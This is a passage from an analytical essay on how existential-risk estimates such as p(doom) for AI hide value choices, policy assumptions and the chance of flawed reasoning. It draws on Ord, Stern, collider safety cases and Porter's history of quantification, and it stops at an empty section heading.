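Cremer and Kemp are only partly right. A student who hasn't chosen a career can still see that leaving school at 14 would rule out most careers. Similarly, a large asteroid would rule out nearly every future that anyone wants, as they allow. Their argument is stronger for outcomes that some people would not mind. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Foraging can't feed eight billion people, so billions would die, which almost everyone would deplore. But whether the survivors' distant descendants would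 have lost something terrible depends on what one thinks a good life requires.

This choice is therefore hidden. Ord's one in six covers the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but readers can't tell how much of it comes from futures that they would also call catastrophic. Cremer and Kemp prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect, because he states his vision of a good future openly and readers can reject it.

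Their remedy is to study how likely extinction is separately from whether and why it would be bad. Extinction suits this approach because a utilitarian, a Catholic and someone who thinks the planet would be better off without humans can all agree on whether it has happened, despite their very different values. Some cases are borderline, such as descendants who have altered themselves so much that they are no longer *Homo sapiens*, but an estimator can say in a sentence how to treat them.

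Extinction can be defined neutrally, but reporting it alone is not neutral, because that leaves out every other outcome, however bad. Futures in which most people survive account for 26 of the 46 points in Christiano's list. A government that considered only his chance of mass death would in effect treat a permanent dystopia as harmless. Giving a separate figure for each outcome avoids this, because readers can add up the ones they care about.

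### What people do in the meantime

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how hard people try to prevent it. Christiano's figures take into account the efforts he expects people to make. When a reader asked him to imagine no effort, he raised the chance that AI built by humans would take over from 15% to about 50%. If people never made any effort, he thought a takeover would eventually be 80 to 90% likely, provided nothing else went wrong first. But he doubted that "no effort" described a coherent situation.

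A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why it might not. Researchers can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody would try to deflect it. A government needs that estimate to decide whether to pay for a deflection programme. An estimate that assumed a successful programme would be close to zero, and it would become wrong if the government cancelled the programme because of it. With climate change, researchers can compare each policy with a world in which people burn fuel without regard to the climate.

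There is no equivalent starting point for AI. Without human activity there would be no AI, and so no risk from it. Companies also put some effort into controlling their systems, because customers want products that follow instructions. The commenter goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for existential risk from AI, since a forecaster can still describe a particular set of policies and estimate the risk under it. But an estimate without such a description is hard to use.

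Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly for this reason. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the probability of catastrophe if people take a particular action. He also warns that people who give the same number may have completely different ideas about how the world works.

| | First adviser | Second adviser |
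|---|---|---|
| Chance of an international treaty on AI | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of catastrophe with the treaty | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it | 34% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of catastrophe** | **10%** | **10%** |

The first adviser's total is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 34%, or 10%. Both advisers have the same p(doom), but the first thinks the treaty lowers the risk by 32 percentage points and the second thinks it makes no difference. The minister therefore needs the estimates with and without the treaty, not just their average. If the minister finds 10% reassuring and abandons the treaty, the first adviser's estimate will rise to 34%.

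Yudkowsky suggests asking people instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Readers of the thread pointed out that it is unclear whose policy he means, since a rule for one country's regulators is very different from a treaty, and how much risk can remain before a policy no longer counts as preventing extinction. People who answer his question must therefore decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable, which is another value choice. One reader compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the next 50 years. No policy could have guaranteed that, though some would have made an invasion less likely. Another reader thought the most useful numbers are those given with a description of both the technical situation and the precautions people take, which seems a better way to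 meet Yudkowsky's own objection.

The post proposes a simpler split, between the risk if someone builds superintelligence soon with present techniques and the risk all things considered. One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first figure might be far too high, and that people would quote it as a forecast. Conditional estimates can also mislead if readers forget the condition.

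The assumption about policy matters particularly when the estimator can influence that policy. Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25% depends partly on what Anthropic will do. It includes the benefit of any care he expects his company to take, and any danger he expects from rivals racing ahead regardless. A listener could easily mistake it for a forecast of something outside anyone's control.

Cremer and Kemp see a similar assumption in *The Precipice*. Ord regards AI as the largest existential risk, yet they say his recommendations support research into making advanced AI safe instead of delaying it, stopping it or putting it under democratic control. They suspect that he either assumes somebody will build advanced AI or wants it built. He may have another reason, such as a belief that a ban would fail, but readers can't tell his reason from his one-in-ten estimate of the risk.

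An estimator can describe one policy in a sentence, but an overall estimate averages over many possible policies, weighted by how likely each one seems. Few people could list their weights, so the choice of weights is partly hidden, often even from the estimator.

### How much the outcome matters

People often use expected value to compare a danger with other problems. With about 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths. At one in 30 million, the expected toll is about 267. (These were the public's two median answers about AI, in percentages and in odds.)

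Both calculations count only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born. Cremer and Kemp cite Jason Matheney's estimate of 10^16 future lives, which is at the low end because it assumes that humanity never leaves the Earth.

| Whose lives count | Number of lives | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 1 in 30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 160 million | 267 |
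| Future people, if humanity stays on Earth | 10^16 | 200 trillion | about 330 million |

The two probabilities differ by a factor of 600,000, and the two numbers of lives differ by a factor of 1.25 million. The moral decision about whether to count future lives therefore affects the expected loss here more than the disagreement about the probability does. Someone who gives the lower probability but counts future lives gets a larger expected loss than someone who gives the higher probability and counts only the living.

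Suppose a safety programme would reduce the chance of extinction by one-hundredth of its current value, and the government values each life at £2 million. If only people alive today count, the programme is worth £3.2 trillion when the chance of extinction is 2%, but about £5 million when it is one in 30 million. If future people count as well, the programme is worth nearly £7 trillion even when the chance is one in 30 million.

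Philosophers have long argued about whether preventing a person's birth deprives anyone of anything. Cremer and Kemp cite Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it might cause, not because billions of people would never be born. On her view, the second row of the table should be left out of the calculation. A probability of 2% doesn't show whether the person who gave it agrees with her.

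Expected-value reasoning also requires a value for the benefits of taking the risk. Growiec and Prettner compare futures in which AI makes humanity immensely rich with futures in which it takes over and people die out, and ask what a benevolent planner would choose. Their planner would spend a great deal to avoid extinction, even if extinction were unlikely. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI.

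This result depends on how much extra wealth can improve a life. In a simplified version, a year of life at today's standard is worth 1 and a year in which nobody exists is worth 0. AI will either kill everyone, with probability *p*, or raise the value of each year to *V*. Without AI, life goes on as before. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*) × *V* is greater than 1, so the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 1 − 1/*V*. That limit is about 9% if wealth can raise the value of a year only to 1.1, and 99% if wealth can raise it to 100.

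Growiec and Prettner assume a realistic aversion to risk, and say that only utility with no upper limit can overturn their main result. Even then, the planner would pay remarkably large sums to reduce the danger. But in the simplified version, two people with the same p(doom) of 20% could reasonably disagree about whether to build the technology, because one may expect greater benefits from it.

### Pascal's wager

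If the stakes are high enough, almost any probability can seem to justify action. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think it very unlikely that he exists, because belief might bring eternal happiness and disbelief might bring eternal punishment. An infinite gain multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the size of the probability doesn't matter.

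Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning behind some of the concern about AI. People who regard the loss of every possible future life as unfathomably bad will conclude that extinction risk should always be everyone's top priority, however small it is.

The comparison with Pascal's argument doesn't quite work when 10^16 lives are at stake, because the number is finite and the probability still matters. But some estimates of the number of future lives are much larger. Cremer and Kemp report Bostrom's suggestion that humanity's descendants might run 10^58 happy simulated lives. Even a 1 in 10^24 chance of losing those would mean an expected loss of 10^34 lives, which makes the argument work much like Pascal's.

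A traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that there might be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest, and nobody can show that this god is less likely than Pascal's. Similarly, suppose a law to slow down AI has a one in 30 million chance of preventing extinction. It might also cause extinction, perhaps by letting a less careful country take the lead. When the probabilities are so small, nobody can tell which is larger, so we don't know whether the huge number of future lives counts for the law or against it.

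None of this affects people who think the danger is large. Ord puts the risk from AI at one in ten. If, for simplicity, we treat that whole figure as the risk of extinction, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be 800 million, which would be reason enough to act without counting anybody else. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is very likely, so he doesn't need the wager either.

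If a 1% chance of billions of deaths were a well-founded estimate, it would be sensible to spend a lot on reducing it. Engineers will replace a critical part in a nuclear reactor if it has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and people consider this reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor extend their warning about Pascal's wager to the 1% estimate because it would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, but acting on a risk that large isn't Pascal's reasoning. The real problem is that the 1% isn't well supported by evidence, not that it is used in an expected-value calculation.

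### Extinction as a discount rate

An estimate of extinction can also appear inside a calculation about something else. The British government commissioned the economist Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change, and he reported in 2006. He had to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with benefits that would mostly go to later generations. Many economists give people's welfare less weight the later they live. Stern thought this unethical, with one exception, which was that later generations might never exist. He therefore reduced the weight by only 0.1% a year, to represent the chance of extinction. (He discounted sums of money faster, because he expected later generations to be richer.)

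If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, its chance of dying out within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The Stern Review remarked that this seemed high. It is higher than the median estimates of extinction by 2100 from both the superforecasters and the experts in the 2022 tournament, though few people consider Stern an alarmist.

The rate made a large difference to Stern's conclusions. At 0.1% a year, a person living a century from now has about 90% of the weight of a person living today. The American economist William Nordhaus used 1.5% a year, which reduces the weight to about 23%. Much of the argument over Stern's call for rapid cuts in emissions was about which rate to use. A higher estimate of extinction risk would have weakened Stern's case, because it makes future people less likely to exist and so gives them less weight.

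The same arithmetic also affects the table of expected losses. If the risk stays at 0.1% a year forever, humanity's chance of surviving another 10,000 years is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. Its expected future is about 1,000 years, which at 130 million births a year means about 130 billion future people rather than 10^16. With a one in 30 million chance of losing them, the expected loss is about 4,300 lives instead of 330 million.

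To reach 10^16 births at the present rate, humanity would have to last about 77 million years, so the annual risk would have to fall almost to zero and stay there. Stern's constant rate is probably too pessimistic because it excludes that possibility. Even a 1% chance of it would raise the expected number of future people to about 100 trillion. The value of the future therefore depends on how likely the risk is to fall that far and stay there, a probability that people who quote 10^16 rarely mention.

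In most estimates of existential risk, the probability is separate from the weight given to the outcome. The weight becomes hidden when someone moves directly from a probability to a ranking of priorities. In Stern's case the probability was hidden, since a reader who saw only his estimate of the cost of climate change would not have known that it included a probability of extinction.

### Who has to justify what

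Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using estimates of existential risk, though not to academics or companies doing so, partly for a political reason. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who offers odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, because people can ignore the odds. But a minister who restricts an industry has to explain the decision to the people it burdens. If the decision rests on a forecaster's estimate, the forecaster must be able to explain that estimate.

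They think this matters most when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is a restriction on open models, AI systems that anybody can download and alter. Many companies and individuals benefit from these models. A government that restricted them would be asking those people to make a sacrifice because of a danger that some of them consider imaginary, and telling them that experts put the risk at 10% would not explain much.

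Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they examine why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. They say that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone ever used them to argue for restrictions.

Several readers replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that leaving AI unrestricted is safe either. One reader imagined a spaceship full of giant aliens landing on Earth. People would have no past landings to count and no theory of alien behaviour, but they would still expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public until it understood them better.

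Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. Requiring a net benefit when the risk is negligible rules out any precaution that costs more than its side benefits are worth. Fire insurance would fail this test, since it is a bad purchase for a house that will never burn. The test is a good way to find policies that everyone can support, but a policy that fails it may still be justified.

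Applying the principle of public justification only to the state also raises a difficulty. Suppose a company privately estimates a 10% chance that its next system will cause a catastrophe, and builds it anyway. It has exposed billions of people to that risk without giving them a say, on the basis of a controversial belief they could reasonably reject. It makes sense to demand more of governments, because they can imprison people and companies can't. But if the principle protects developers from a minister's guess about the risk, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also protect everyone else when developers act on their own guess.

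The law places the burden of proof differently in different fields. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, while a publisher doesn't have to show that a new book is harmless. People who compare AI to medicines will want its makers to show that it is acceptably safe, and people who compare it to books will want regulators to show that it is harmful. An estimate of the probability of extinction can't settle which comparison is better.

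The burden of proof matters most when knowledge is poor. Suppose a government has calculated that a restriction on AI is worth imposing if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.5%, but its officials can say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%. Neither supporters of the restriction nor AI developers can prove their case. The government will therefore leave AI alone if supporters must show that the chance is above 0.5%, and restrict it on the same evidence if developers must show that the chance is below 0.5%. If an official instead reports a single best guess of 1%, the restriction appears to follow from the arithmetic, which hides the choice between the two rules.

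Narayanan and Kapoor, like Cremer and Kemp, distrust estimates of existential risk from AI, but this choice leads the two pairs to different policy conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord didn't recommend measures such as a moratorium or a survey of citizens, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking.

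## Dangers and errors that no model contains

Once officials know what an estimate covers and who has the burden of proof, they should still ask what the estimator missed. The list of dangers may be incomplete, or the reasoning about a listed danger may contain a mistake.

The chemists who approved CFCs never considered the ozone layer. The Americans who designed the Castle Bravo bomb knew that testing it in 1954 would be dangerous, but they expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that experts in a hard science made this error while knowing that the stakes were high.

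### The ozone layer

CFCs replaced refrigerator gases that were poisonous or could catch fire. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, who led their development, showed that one of them was neither poisonous nor flammable by inhaling it and using it to blow out a candle. CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are very stable, but that stability also means that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. They therefore reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, which destroys ozone. Repeating the safety tests more carefully would have made the assessors more confident without revealing this danger.

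Stirling notes that the early warnings about these chemicals came from dissenters. The danger to ozone was missing from the list until 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy it. Researchers could then estimate the damage, but their models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds and predicted a gradual thinning. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

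The case shows that a competent assessment can miss a serious harm completely, but not how often that happens, because people remember the surprises that turned out badly. To calculate a rate, we would also have to count the chemicals that passed their tests and never caused unexpected harm.

### One in 30 for the unforeseen

Ord puts the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at one in 30, which equals his figure for engineered pandemics and is 33 times his figure for nuclear war. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* quotes his supporting thought experiment, in which scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of the ones in his book. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, and genetic engineering and serious discussion of AI came later still.

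Taken at face value, the thought experiment supports a much higher estimate of the risk from unforeseen dangers. Dangers that the scientists of 1930 would have missed make up nearly all the risk in Ord's table, but he gives unforeseen dangers only about a fifth of his total (one in 30 out of one in six). According to the essay, his main reason for not going higher is that he expects people to be making more effort to reduce existential risk by the time new dangers appear. The comparison with 1930 is also less alarming than it sounds, because none of the dangers those scientists would have missed has destroyed humanity so far.

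The record of past discoveries could support an estimate of how many new dangers people will find, but not of how probable those dangers are. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw no particular sign of our running out of new dangers to find, and suggested that somebody plot the dates of discovery. If the plot implied that people would find five more in the next century, those five would need an average probability of about 0.7% each to add up to one in 30. Ord's figures for the human-made dangers that scientists began to take seriously in the past hundred years range from 0.1% for nuclear war to 10% for AI. Five dangers at 0.1% would give a total of 0.5%, and five at 10% would give 41%.

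The essay found only one other explicit estimate. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong gave "unknown consequences" a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. Ord's figure, one in 30, is 33 times higher, which is well outside the factor of three that he allows for error. But Pamlin and Armstrong rated unknown dangers higher relative to known ones than Ord did. Their 0.1% is about three times the total of their figures for every other danger except AI, while Ord's one in 30 is only a little over half of his equivalent total.

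The figure for unforeseen risk also depends on how the list of risks is divided. One reader of the essay remarked that Ord's categories are so broad that few dangers may fall outside them, though each could contain unforeseen dangers. An entirely new way for AI to cause a catastrophe could count as either AI risk or unforeseen risk, so two people with the same beliefs could give different figures.

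If the causes are independent, leaving the entry out would only lower Ord's total from about 18% to 15%. Comparing the entry with other rows is more of a problem. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes the entry as surprisingly high relative to the others, but takes no position on whether it should be higher or lower. Most readers will be in the same position, because they have nothing to check it against.

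Ord accepts that nobody can work directly on an unforeseen danger, but hopes that a world that takes its future more seriously would lower the risk anyway. By giving unforeseen dangers their own row in his table, he admits that his list is incomplete. But once he adds the estimate for that row into his total risk of one in six, readers of the total can't separate it from the dangers he has evidence for, and his ignorance looks like a measured risk.

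### Whether "none of the above" can have a probability

Some writers think no number belongs in that row. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible AI disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They argue that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when analysts can't list the outcomes.

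This is a good objection to assigning a probability to "something unforeseen will go wrong with AI", which could mean anything from a broken website to a war. It is weaker against Ord's entry. "An existential catastrophe from a human-made cause that is not on the list" is about as well defined as "existential catastrophe" itself, because it specifies the outcome and leaves out only how it would happen, so a person can have a credence in it.

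Philosophers call never having thought of a possibility *unawareness*. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) starts from the puzzle that people seem to learn which situations are likely to surprise them, even though they can't choose what they are unaware of and new possibilities take them by surprise. A chemist working with a new class of compounds has more reason to expect a surprise than one dissolving salt. Such experience can support a credence in "something else", although it is evidence about how complete the chemist's list of possibilities is, not about any particular missing item.

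People must also decide how to adjust their existing probabilities when they discover a new possibility. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that the old probabilities should shrink but stay in proportion. Suppose a detective gives one suspect a 60% chance of being guilty and another 40%, then discovers a third who is 50% likely to be guilty. The first two probabilities fall to 30% and 20%.

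Steele and Stefánsson deny that old probabilities always stay in proportion when a new possibility comes to light. In one of their examples, a person sees their partner enter a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and suspects an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party, which makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship. Lists of existential risks have the same problem. If people discovered a much easier way to make pathogens, the risk from engineered pandemics would rise relative to the risk from asteroids. So even if the estimate of one in 30 for unforeseen risks were exactly right, the discoveries behind those risks could still change the proportions between the other estimates.

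### Flaws in the argument

A complete list doesn't protect an estimate from mistakes in reasoning. Suppose that a safety report calculates a one in a billion chance of disaster. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance of disaster *if the report's argument is sound*. The argument must be either sound or flawed, so the full probability is the sum of two terms:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

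The report gives only the probability of disaster if its argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000.

| | Chance of this case | Chance of disaster in this case | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument is sound | 0.999 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Argument is flawed | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

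The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second row. If a refined calculation lowered the report's figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study of retracted papers in a large medical database. About six in 100,000 papers had been retracted, but the study estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes in arithmetic are common too, and hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong even though lives depend on them.

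A flaw can also lie in the background theory or in the model. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its true age. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. With the same two assumptions about flaws, a calculated risk of 10% becomes 9.99%.

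### The first collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that a collision might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions throughout space, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. In 1999 one group used a version of this argument to put the risk from a new collider at Brookhaven below two in a billion per year.

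Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. The chance of disaster given a mistake would then have to be below about one in 1.5 million for the second term of the formula to be no bigger than the calculated risk.

In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The argument relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed anything else.

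### Extinctions leave nobody to record them

Imagine two possible universes, each with 1,000 inhabited planets. In one, the collisions are harmless and all 1,000 planets survive. In the other, collisions have destroyed 990 of them. The people on the remaining ten look back on a history without a catastrophe, just as everyone in the safe universe does. They can't tell from their own survival alone which universe they are in. (Philosophers disagree about whether they should favour the safe one because it would contain more people like them.)

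Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by considering when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a catastrophe reached them. The Earth formed fairly late, so the catastrophes must be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year. Their reasoning could also be flawed, since it depends on a complicated model of how fast planets form.

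Beard and colleagues call the gap in the record an "anthropic shadow" and say that most estimates of existential risk ignore it. They report that David Manheim found it made past pandemics a much less certain guide to future ones. The size of the gap depends on how many people a disaster kills, and only a disaster that left no observers would be completely hidden. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave many people to record it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence about how likely such a war is.

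One of the few arguments that cover dangers nobody has thought of is based on how long humanity has survived. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural dangers had a 1% chance of destroying humanity in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be 0.99^2,000, or about one in 500 million. The risk from natural dangers, including undiscovered ones, must therefore be far lower. Kattan's *Extinction risks and resilience* cites an upper bound of one in 870,000 per year, from a 2019 paper that Ord co-wrote, based on the longer record of the whole human genus.

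Mammal species typically last something like a million years, so the bound is probably not far off. A sceptic can object that an extinct species could not do the calculation, but that objection does not apply to other mammals, because humans can count their extinctions.

The argument doesn't help with human-made dangers, because people have had the means to cause a global catastrophe for only about 80 years. Even if the risk were 2.8% a year, humanity would have about a 10% chance of surviving those 80 years, yet the risk over a century would be 94%. Our survival so far is therefore almost no evidence for Ord's one in 30, or any lower figure.

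### The inputs that nobody can calculate

By 2008 people were worrying that the Large Hadron Collider might create black holes. Its safety analysis gave three arguments, each meant to work if the previous one failed. Any black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made equally dangerous ones. If they somehow lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approve of this approach. If three independent arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

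Ord and colleagues still thought the analysis should not settle the matter. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of disaster would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. If there was a one in 10,000 chance that the whole case for safety was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a further argument, but conceded that "we really have very little idea" what the figure should be.

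Narayanan and Kapoor make this a general objection. They agree that forecasters should allow for the possibility that their models are wrong. But no model can supply the probability that it is wrong, or the risk if it is, so forecasters have to guess. In the safety report example, the total risk stays at one in a billion if the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a billion, but rises to about one in 10,000 if that chance is one in ten. Records of retractions and dosing errors give a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed, but no information about how often a flawed safety argument leads to the end of the world.

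*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the demand for better evidence by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 engineers warned that the launch might be unsafe, but NASA went ahead, and the seven people on board were killed. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper argues that when a choice is unavoidable, it has to rest on rough and disputed probabilities. That is true, and it justifies using a guess, but it gives no reason to trust the guess.

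The formula is therefore better at exposing false confidence than at producing a replacement estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the Geneva safety analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^−40. Even if the chance of a flaw in the analysis and the chance of disaster given a flaw were each one in a billion, the total would be 10^−18, or 10^22 times higher than 10^−40. A minister who hears "one in a billion" can reasonably ask for a second, independent argument, but can't conclude that the true risk is one in a million.

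### Which way ignorance moves an estimate

Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for flaws in a calculation will almost always raise an extremely low estimate of risk, because practically any other value is higher. They were responding to the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a risk as raise it. Very high estimates will almost always fall, for the same reason. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% leaves a 0.01% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If his reasoning has a one in 100 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be only 10% in that case, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises to about 0.9%, roughly 90 times as high.

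For some actions the errors should cancel out. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but there is no known way it could, so disaster seems just as likely to follow from *not* dropping it.

Adding an overlooked danger to a list can only raise the total risk. But people also overlook safeguards, and Ord's table has no row for unforeseen ones. Some listed dangers also turn out not to exist. Wiblin and colleagues recount that scientists on the wartime project to build the atomic bomb feared it might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. They thought this unlikely but worried that their calculations had missed something, so they allowed for a danger that didn't exist.

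*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* considers whether recently discovered dangers look worse only because people understand them least. Ord made a similar point about asteroids, which would seem a plausible cause of extinction to anyone who didn't know how long humanity had survived them. The essay calls this explanation unconvincing because nothing like modern technology existed for most of human history. This is a reason to rely less on the long record of survival, but it doesn't show that the newest dangers are as large as they look.

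People who doubt an argument should move towards what they would believe without it, but for AI they disagree about what that would be. Suppose two people accept Joseph Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% and then decide that his reasoning has a 50% chance of being worthless. One sees AI as another invention and would otherwise put the risk at 0.1%, so her estimate falls to about 2.6%. The other compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species and would otherwise put the risk at 30%, so his estimate rises to 17.5%.

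## How a number gains authority

Few people who hear that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe see the reasoning behind the figure, so they have to judge it by who said it and by its numerical form. Narayanan and Kapoor think the form matters, because most probabilities people meet, such as an insurer's, come from a tested method. People therefore tend to take a risk more seriously when it has a number attached, even if the number is a guess.

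### Porter's explanation

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter asked why officials and experts rely so heavily on calculation. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, Porter (1996) argues that they do so partly because of pressure from outsiders, in addition to the common explanation that they want to be like physicists. Specialists who know and trust one another can settle questions by judgement, but when rivals, courts or voters distrust them, they adopt rules of calculation that other people can inspect. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because the result looks impersonal and strangers can use it without knowing who produced it.

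If he is right, an expert who relies entirely on numbers may be in a weak position. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that a company's figures often mislead people unless an expert interprets them. Regulators wanted standard categories because they feared that investors would otherwise lose confidence, and the accountants mostly lost. Published accounts therefore seldom include the auditor's opinion of whether the business is sound, though that opinion might be more useful than anything else in them. Doctors had enough standing to keep using their judgement for much longer. Porter says in an interview that "there's certainly power in having the authority to deviate from the rules" (Porter and Florin, in *The Greatest Number*).

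### The Kings River dam

One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and waterways. Early in the 20th century, people usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book. From 1936 the law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that the benefits would exceed the costs. Railways and electricity companies, which disliked competition from public canals and dams, sent representatives to congressional hearings to question the Corps's freight forecasts, sampling methods and interest rates. They rarely stopped a project, but they forced the Corps to explain how it got its numbers.

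The Army Corps of Engineers had its worst fight with another government agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Local landowners cared which agency built it because the Bureau didn't allow anyone to own more than 160 acres of the land it irrigated, a rule that big growers hated (KVPR's *The Story of Pine Flat Dam* (2025)). A presidential directive was meant to settle the matter by arithmetic. The Corps would build the dam if most of its benefits came from flood control, and the Bureau would build it if most came from irrigation.

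But the agencies calculated benefits in different ways and reached contradictory answers. Suppose the dam would prevent $800,000 of flood damage a year and supply existing farms with water worth $1 million. It would also let farmers grow $500,000 of crops on land that used to be flooded in spring and parched in summer. Flood control is worth more than irrigation, $1.3 million to $1 million, if those crops count as a benefit of flood control, but irrigation is worth more, $1.5 million to $800,000, if they count as a benefit of irrigation.

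Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the political fighting lasted more than a decade. According to KVPR, President Truman held back the money until the agencies had settled their dispute. The Corps eventually won and built the dam between 1947 and 1954.

The calculation failed to settle the dispute because the two sides had not agreed on the rules. To avoid another such fight, officials developed uniform methods for measuring costs and benefits, and increasingly hired academic economists to apply them. The agencies lost some of their freedom but gained figures that their rivals found harder to dismiss. Porter describes the economists' influence as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", since people involved them in important decisions because they assumed the economists were only following rules.

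Porter's account explains why people accept numbers, not whether the numbers are right. It may also fit the United States better than other places. *In Numbers We Trust*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts America's open, quantitative and adversarial regulation with a British preference for private understandings between officials and industry.

### Putting unlike things on one scale

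To add up the benefits of a dam, someone has to express flood protection, cheap electricity and extra crops in dollars. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call this commensuration, which means comparing different things by a common measure. They consider it a form of power as well as a technique, because the people who choose the measure also decide which differences to ignore.

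Some people refuse to give a number at all. In the 1970s the Yavapai people of Fort McDowell, Arizona, opposed a dam that would have flooded much of their reservation. Many of them objected to putting any price on the land, not just to the price offered. Naming a higher price would have conceded that the land was something that could be sold.

Tables of existential risks put different dangers on one scale by giving each a probability. A government needs some such comparison to divide one budget among them, but the probabilities, such as Ord's for asteroids and AI, don't show how much anyone knows about each danger. A "risk of existential catastrophe" also combines different outcomes in one number, since it covers both extinction and survivable dystopias.

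### The reactor safety study

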